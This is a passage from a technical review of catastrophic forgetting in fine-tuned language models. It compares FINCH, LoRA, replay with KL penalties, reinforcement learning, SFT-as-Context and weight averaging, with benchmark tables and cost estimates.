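| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, general change |
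|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Standard, small fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Qwen3-4B learned less than a third as much with TALR as with standard fine-tuning, probably because TALR gave less weight to the tokens for the new names and facts.

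Across the three tasks and two models, standard fine-tuning lost 61.9 points in total and FINCH lost 3.9, about 93% less. FINCH was less successful at keeping Qwen3-4B's confidence in line with its accuracy. After training on the invented authors, the model's Brier score, which measures error in stated confidence, worsened by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with standard fine-tuning.

The comparison probably overstates FINCH's advantage. Prashant and colleagues chose the standard fine-tuning settings that scored best on the new task, the practice that Joshi and colleagues found so damaging. The small fixed rate is at the other extreme, and a model trained at a rate between the two might have learned most of the facts with much less forgetting. FINCH is simple enough to be worth trying when a constant rate fails, but nobody has yet shown that it beats a constant rate chosen both to learn the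 new task and to limit forgetting.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 128 times fewer than full fine-tuning. It can still change all 16.8 million weights by large amounts, because the update it adds, BA, is itself a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. LoRA limits only the directions of the change. Each row of BA is a mixture of the 16 rows of A, so the layer's output stays the same for any input at right angles to all 16. LoRA can do a lot of harm if ordinary text produces activations that lie mostly along those rows.

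The belief that LoRA forgets less comes largely from a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which reported that LoRA both learned and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. They got the same result when they did this too. But when they compared a whole range of learning rates on GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on mathematics.

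This held only when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW, the most common optimizer, forgot least when fine-tuned with AdamW, and models pretrained with Muon, a newer one, did best with Muon. Since several recent large models used Muon, a developer should check which optimizer a model was pretrained with before choosing full fine-tuning.

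Other results that seem to favour LoRA don't compare the methods at equal task performance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks, compared with 0.6 for LoRA. But full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks less well. In the FINCH experiments, LoRA came within 1.3 points of standard fine-tuning on the new facts and forgot somewhat less, but the standard runs again used the settings that were best for learning.

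There is better evidence for choosing LoRA over its variants. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, tuning the learning rate for each and running each with three seeds. LoRA raised the loss on general text the least in four of six mathematics comparisons and in both programming comparisons. After programming training, Llama 3.1 8B's loss on general text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the original weights. PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher than LoRA on one programming test and about a point lower on another.

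For all six methods, restoring the strongest components of each weight matrix to their original state reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker ones, but it could also remove what the model had learned. With LoRA, it lowered the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B by one point and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 27 points.

Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that introduced or tested such methods. Only seven clearly documented trying at least three learning rates for both the new method and the main method it was compared with, and choosing among them on separate validation data. Many published claims that one variant beats another may therefore reflect the choice of learning rate.

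LoRA is still a sensible way to save memory. A developer who can use either method should try both at several learning rates and compare the general ability of runs that do equally well on the task.

### Penalising changes in the output

A developer can also limit how far training changes the model's predictions, rather than its weights. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to choose from lists of options, such as 77 kinds of banking request. They added a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities for other tokens moved away from the original model's.

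After nearly 3,000 steps on requests of this kind alone, accuracy on the banking task had risen by 7.7 points, and the average on general tests, including mathematics and instruction following, had not changed. But the model scored 4 points lower when it had to choose answers to MMLU's general knowledge questions. The penalty didn't stop the model's preferences among the listed options from changing, because the training was meant to change them.

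Training on a mixture that also included reasoning questions and long documents avoided the loss on MMLU and still gained 6.2 points on banking. This training lasted only 375 steps, which may partly explain the result.

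## Replay, self-generated data and reinforcement learning

A developer can also reduce forgetting with replay, which mixes general text into the training data. Replay nearly eliminated forgetting in recent experiments, though most of them used very small models. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it needs an automatic way to score answers. If a model is already damaged, the developer can reduce the harm by averaging its weights with the original model's, or by having the original model write the final answer.

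### How replay works

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains nothing that penalises the loss of old abilities. Replay adds a penalty:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

Here λ sets how much the old data counts. Suppose a batch has 90 support tickets and 10 general texts, all of equal length, and the average loss is 1.5 on the tickets and 2.0 on the general texts. The average loss over the whole batch is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.55, which is about 0.9 × (1.5 + 0.11 × 2.0). Mixing in 10% general data therefore amounts to a λ of about 0.11. This is fairly weak protection, since an update that lowers the ticket loss by 0.1 still lowers the batch's average loss even if it raises the general loss by 0.8.

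The 10% should be a share of tokens rather than texts. If each ticket has 200 tokens and each general text has 2,000, ten general texts contain more tokens than 90 tickets. Adding 10% general data while keeping all the tickets takes about 11% more computation than training on the tickets alone.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat forgetting as drift in the model's predictions on its pretraining text. They compare two ways of measuring the loss on old data. One is the usual next-token loss. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's:

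KL = Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new)

Suppose the original model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "rug" 0.4 after "The cat sat on the". If fine-tuning changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. If the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero and the penalty has no effect on the weights. The next-token loss would still push the probability of "mat" towards 1 whenever "mat" came next in the replayed text.

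Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With standard fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the web text. It forgot least with the KL penalty, and only slightly more with next-token replay. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more than with standard fine-tuning, but every method used the same learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA.

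With replay, a model with 6 million parameters could also train at a high learning rate with little forgetting, reaching the same loss on new text in fewer steps.

### When the original data is not public

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so most people who fine-tune a model have to replay something else. They can use another model's public data, such as Olmo 3's, or text generated by the model they are fine-tuning.

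Marek's group generated such text by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins every pretraining document. Although this is an instruct model, its output closely resembled pretraining data. The first three samples were a clinical trial report, a piece about Cinderella and a Python program.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they applied it to Olmo 3's data or to the model's own text. Next-token replay on Olmo 3's data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because it forced the model to learn a new collection of text, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

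The KL penalty takes more computation because the original model must also process the replayed text. Marek's group usually replayed one text for every four new ones. By rules of thumb for training computation, replay with the penalty at that ratio adds about a third, plus the computation needed to generate the replayed text.

They measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, but didn't test instruction following or refusals. Text generated from a bare start marker contains few conversations, so it may protect an instruct model's knowledge better than its behaviour as an assistant.

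In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) generated 100,000 user requests by giving Llama-3-70B-Instruct the marker that opens a user's turn and having it write a request that a user might make. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request. All three models then scored the nine answers, and the researchers kept the best.

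Llama was fine-tuned on a mixture of 83% general data and 17% medical questions and answers. With the generated data, its average on four general tests was 39.2, compared with 39.0 before training. When each of eight public instruction datasets replaced the generated data, the average was between 35.9 and 38.8. The largest differences were in mathematics, where the score stayed at 23.3 with the generated data but fell to between 15 and 17 with four of the public datasets.

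A cheaper version still averaged 38.8, even though Llama wrote only one answer to each request and nobody filtered the answers. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without paying for GPT-4.

Ding and Wang report no run on the medical data alone, which is a serious gap. They trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, the low rate at which Lin and colleagues found little forgetting in smaller models. The medical data might therefore have done almost no harm by itself, and the worst public datasets may have caused most of the damage. Ding and Wang also give no medical scores, so it is unclear how much the model learned from a mixture that was only 17% medical. The results do show that poorly chosen general data can make a model worse.

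### Spare capacity

Replay can't preserve everything if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues showed this by using replay while teaching Spanish to two English models of 6 million parameters each. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost some English whenever it improved at Spanish.

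With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models forgot little but never reached the target loss on Spanish, even after 100 epochs. If the domain loss stalls under strong replay, the model may have run out of capacity, although a poor learning rate could also cause this. Limited capacity is also a possible explanation for catastrophic overtraining, which Rofin and colleagues blame on the falling learning rate.

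A rough calculation suggests that storage capacity won't limit most companies. Marek's group cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model could store at least 14 billion bits. A dataset of 2 million tokens with an initial loss of 1.9 contains about 5.5 million bits that the model can't already predict. Memorising all of it would take 0.04% of the model's capacity. The limit could matter to someone training a one-billion-parameter model on billions of tokens in a new language.

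Most of the models in this work had 46 million parameters or fewer, because the researchers wanted to overtrain them and try many settings. Only the Verilog experiment used a model with a billion parameters. The principle probably applies to larger models, but nobody can yet say how much spare capacity a particular released model has.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers from another source, even when it could already give a correct answer in its own way. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it mainly shifts probability between answers the model already gives.

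Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in proportion, which gives 80% A and 20% B. If the fine-tuning dataset contains only method B, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards 100% B. Both models would always be right, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is ln 2, or 0.69, with reinforcement learning and ln 10, or 2.30, with supervised fine-tuning.

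In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved that in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct solution closest to the original model by this measure. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, trying dozens of settings for each so that the comparison didn't depend on one badly chosen learning rate. Reinforcement learning left scores on general tests almost unchanged. When supervised fine-tuning did equally well on the new task, the model lost more general ability, most of all after training on mathematics.

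#### Why the source of the answers matters

To find out what causes forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The network answered with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so any even digit was correct for an image of a 4. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

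The researchers then calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers and used those for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from training on answers close to the model's own, which is also possible with supervised fine-tuning.

Lai and colleagues had earlier attributed reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to its use of wrong answers, which it makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task. A simple version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as the full method, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from outside the model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. A company could apply the simple version by having its model write several replies to each ticket, training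 it on the correct ones, and repeating the process with the updated model.

The divergence on new tickets is also easy to monitor during training because it requires no old data. But it may be a poor guide when the developer uses replay, because replay is meant to let predictions change on the new task without changing them elsewhere.

#### Where reinforcement learning falls short

Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives. A model that has never seen the name of a product launched last month is very unlikely to write it by chance, so new facts still require supervised training or continued pretraining. Reinforcement learning also takes more computation than supervised training. Eight 400-token attempts, at about 10 operations per parameter per token, take 13 times as much computation as one 400-token supervised example.

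Jin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning. On the six tests outside mathematics, this recovered 85% of what Qwen-2.5-7B had lost during supervised fine-tuning, but only about a third of what the 3-billion-parameter version had lost.

Instruction following barely recovered, despite the improvement in the average. The 7B model had lost about 9 points on it, and reinforcement learning restored only 0.2 of them. Most of the improvement came from three tests of knowledge and truthfulness, each up by about 5.7 points. The reward was for solving mathematics problems, so it did little to reinforce following other instructions.

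In the card game, reinforcement learning restored accuracy under the changed rule only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of games under the original rule. With far more or fewer successes, most attempts at a problem get the same score, so the model has little to learn from. Even within that range, the resulting model rarely beat the best early checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. Someone who has saved that checkpoint may not need reinforcement learning to repair a later one.

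These findings qualify those of Shenfeld and colleagues without contradicting them. Shenfeld's group studied how much an instruct model would lose, while Jin's group mostly studied how much a damaged model could regain. But Jin's group also found that reinforcement learning alone could harm performance outside the training task when the model wasn't yet good enough at the task.

Published models give some support to the idea that reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 11 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they came from. Instruction-following scores fell by 0.2 points on average, with individual changes from −3.5 to +6.5. Eight models that had learned mathematics through supervised fine-tuning lost an average of 18.6 points on the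 same test. But the models trained with reinforcement learning started from specialised reasoning models that scored 37 or 59%, while the starting models for the other eight averaged 71%, so the reinforcement learning group's scores had less room to fall.

### Having the original model write the final answer

Tang and colleagues also measured the damage to 19 models after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, programming or nutrition. General scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Two of the eleven measures, both from nutrition, fell by more than 75 points each. They test whether a model answers in the user's language and whether it recognises that a request has nothing to do with food. One fine-tuned model gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". Without these two measures, the average fall is 23.7 points. Much of the damage therefore looks like specialisation in the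 training format, which is easier to repair than lost knowledge.

One remedy, SFT-as-Context, needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the request first. The original model then receives the request, that answer, and an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a clear error or breaks one of the user's requirements. It then writes the reply that the user sees.

In one example, the user asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, explained entirely in lowercase. The original model used lowercase but got the mathematics wrong, while the fine-tuned model got it right but used capital letters. The original model gave the correct solution in lowercase when its prompt included the fine-tuned model's answer.

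Some of the averages were:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Instruction following, mathematics models, % | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming, % correct | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Questions within a conversation, programming models, % | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition estimates in English, average error (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
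| Recognising requests unrelated to food, % | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Overall, the method kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general ability. A second look at the question doesn't explain these results, because the original model's error on nutrition estimates stayed at 36.6 when it received its own first answer instead.

SFT-as-Context can also do better than always picking the better of the two models' answers. In a test on mathematics problems with formatting rules, at least one of the two models gave a correct and properly formatted answer to 27.2% of the problems, while SFT-as-Context did so for 30.7%.

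The two models don't need to be related. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is available only as a service, had an average error of 17.4 on nutrition estimates, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. When Gemini received Qwen's answers, its error fell to 14.1.

#### Run-time cost and safety

The relative increase in tokens depends on the length of the output used for comparison. For mathematics and programming, the original model's reply was at most 13% as long as the fine-tuned model's output, which included thousands of tokens of reasoning. For nutrition estimates in English, the second reply was about twice as long as the first (823 tokens compared with 415).

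Using both models can take far more computation than using the original model alone. On one set of reading questions, the programming models wrote an average of 10,799 tokens before the original model gave its 8-token answer. A company could avoid this by sending only requests related to the specialty through both models, but it would have to recognise those requests reliably. The user also has to wait for both models in turn, and both have to stay in memory, though the models can share most of their weights if the developer used LoRA.

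SFT-as-Context gives little protection against harmful answers. In a test of seven models, the original models complied with 17% of harmful requests, and versions with their refusals removed complied with 71%. When the original models were given harmful answers as context, they still passed them on in 62% of cases. The instruction asked them to check for errors and unmet requirements, not for safety, so a different instruction might do better.

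### Averaging with the original model

Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models gives a single model, so it adds nothing to the cost of using it. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Soro*, did this for a Tajik-speaking assistant intended for schools in Tajikistan. They trained Google's Gemma 3 base models on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, followed by 40,000 example answers in the style of a teacher. They then averaged each result with Google's instruct version:

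θ_final = 0.8 × θ_Tajik + 0.2 × θ_instruct

The averages on six Tajik tests were:

| Size | Gemma 3 instruct | Tajik model before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 50.4 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| 27B | 55.8 | 62.3 | 63.8 |

Averaging improved Tajik performance and, the developers report, closed most of the remaining gap in English knowledge. However, they tried instruct shares from 5% to 90% and chose the one that scored best on the same Tajik tests, which makes the Tajik gain look slightly larger than it is.

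Some of the improvement may have come from adding Google's post-training, rather than from restoring what the model had forgotten. Let Δ be everything that the Tajik training changed in the base model, and τ the instruction difference. The final model is then

θ_base + 0.8Δ + 0.2τ

Grafting would have added both changes in full, θ_base + Δ + τ. Liashkov and colleagues don't report trying this, so it is unclear whether adding a fifth of Google's post-training change worked better than adding all of it.

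The 80:20 ratio may not suit other models. In the medical experiment by Lin and colleagues, averaging preserved general ability but removed most of the new skill when the learning rate was low. A developer can test several ratios without further training, choose one using a set of domain and general questions, and confirm the choice on a second set.

### Comparing the remedies

Averaging and SFT-as-Context can repair a model that someone else has fine-tuned, while replay and reinforcement learning require another training run. The compute figures for replay and reinforcement learning come from the examples above.

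| Remedy | Data needed | Extra training cost | Extra run-time cost | Domain performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with 10% general data | General text or conversations similar to the original training data | About 11% | None | Probably little, if the model has spare capacity |
| Self-generated replay with a KL penalty | None from outside | About a third, plus generating the text | None | Little with spare capacity; otherwise the model may fail to learn the task |
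| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and a reliable way to score answers | About 13 times the computation per prompt, with eight attempts | None | Little on tasks the model can already sometimes do, but it can't supply missing facts |
| SFT-as-Context | None | None | A second model and a second answer for each request | About 2 points in mathematics and programming |
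| Averaging with the original model | Test questions for choosing the ratio | None | None | From a small gain in Tajik to the loss of most of a medical skill |
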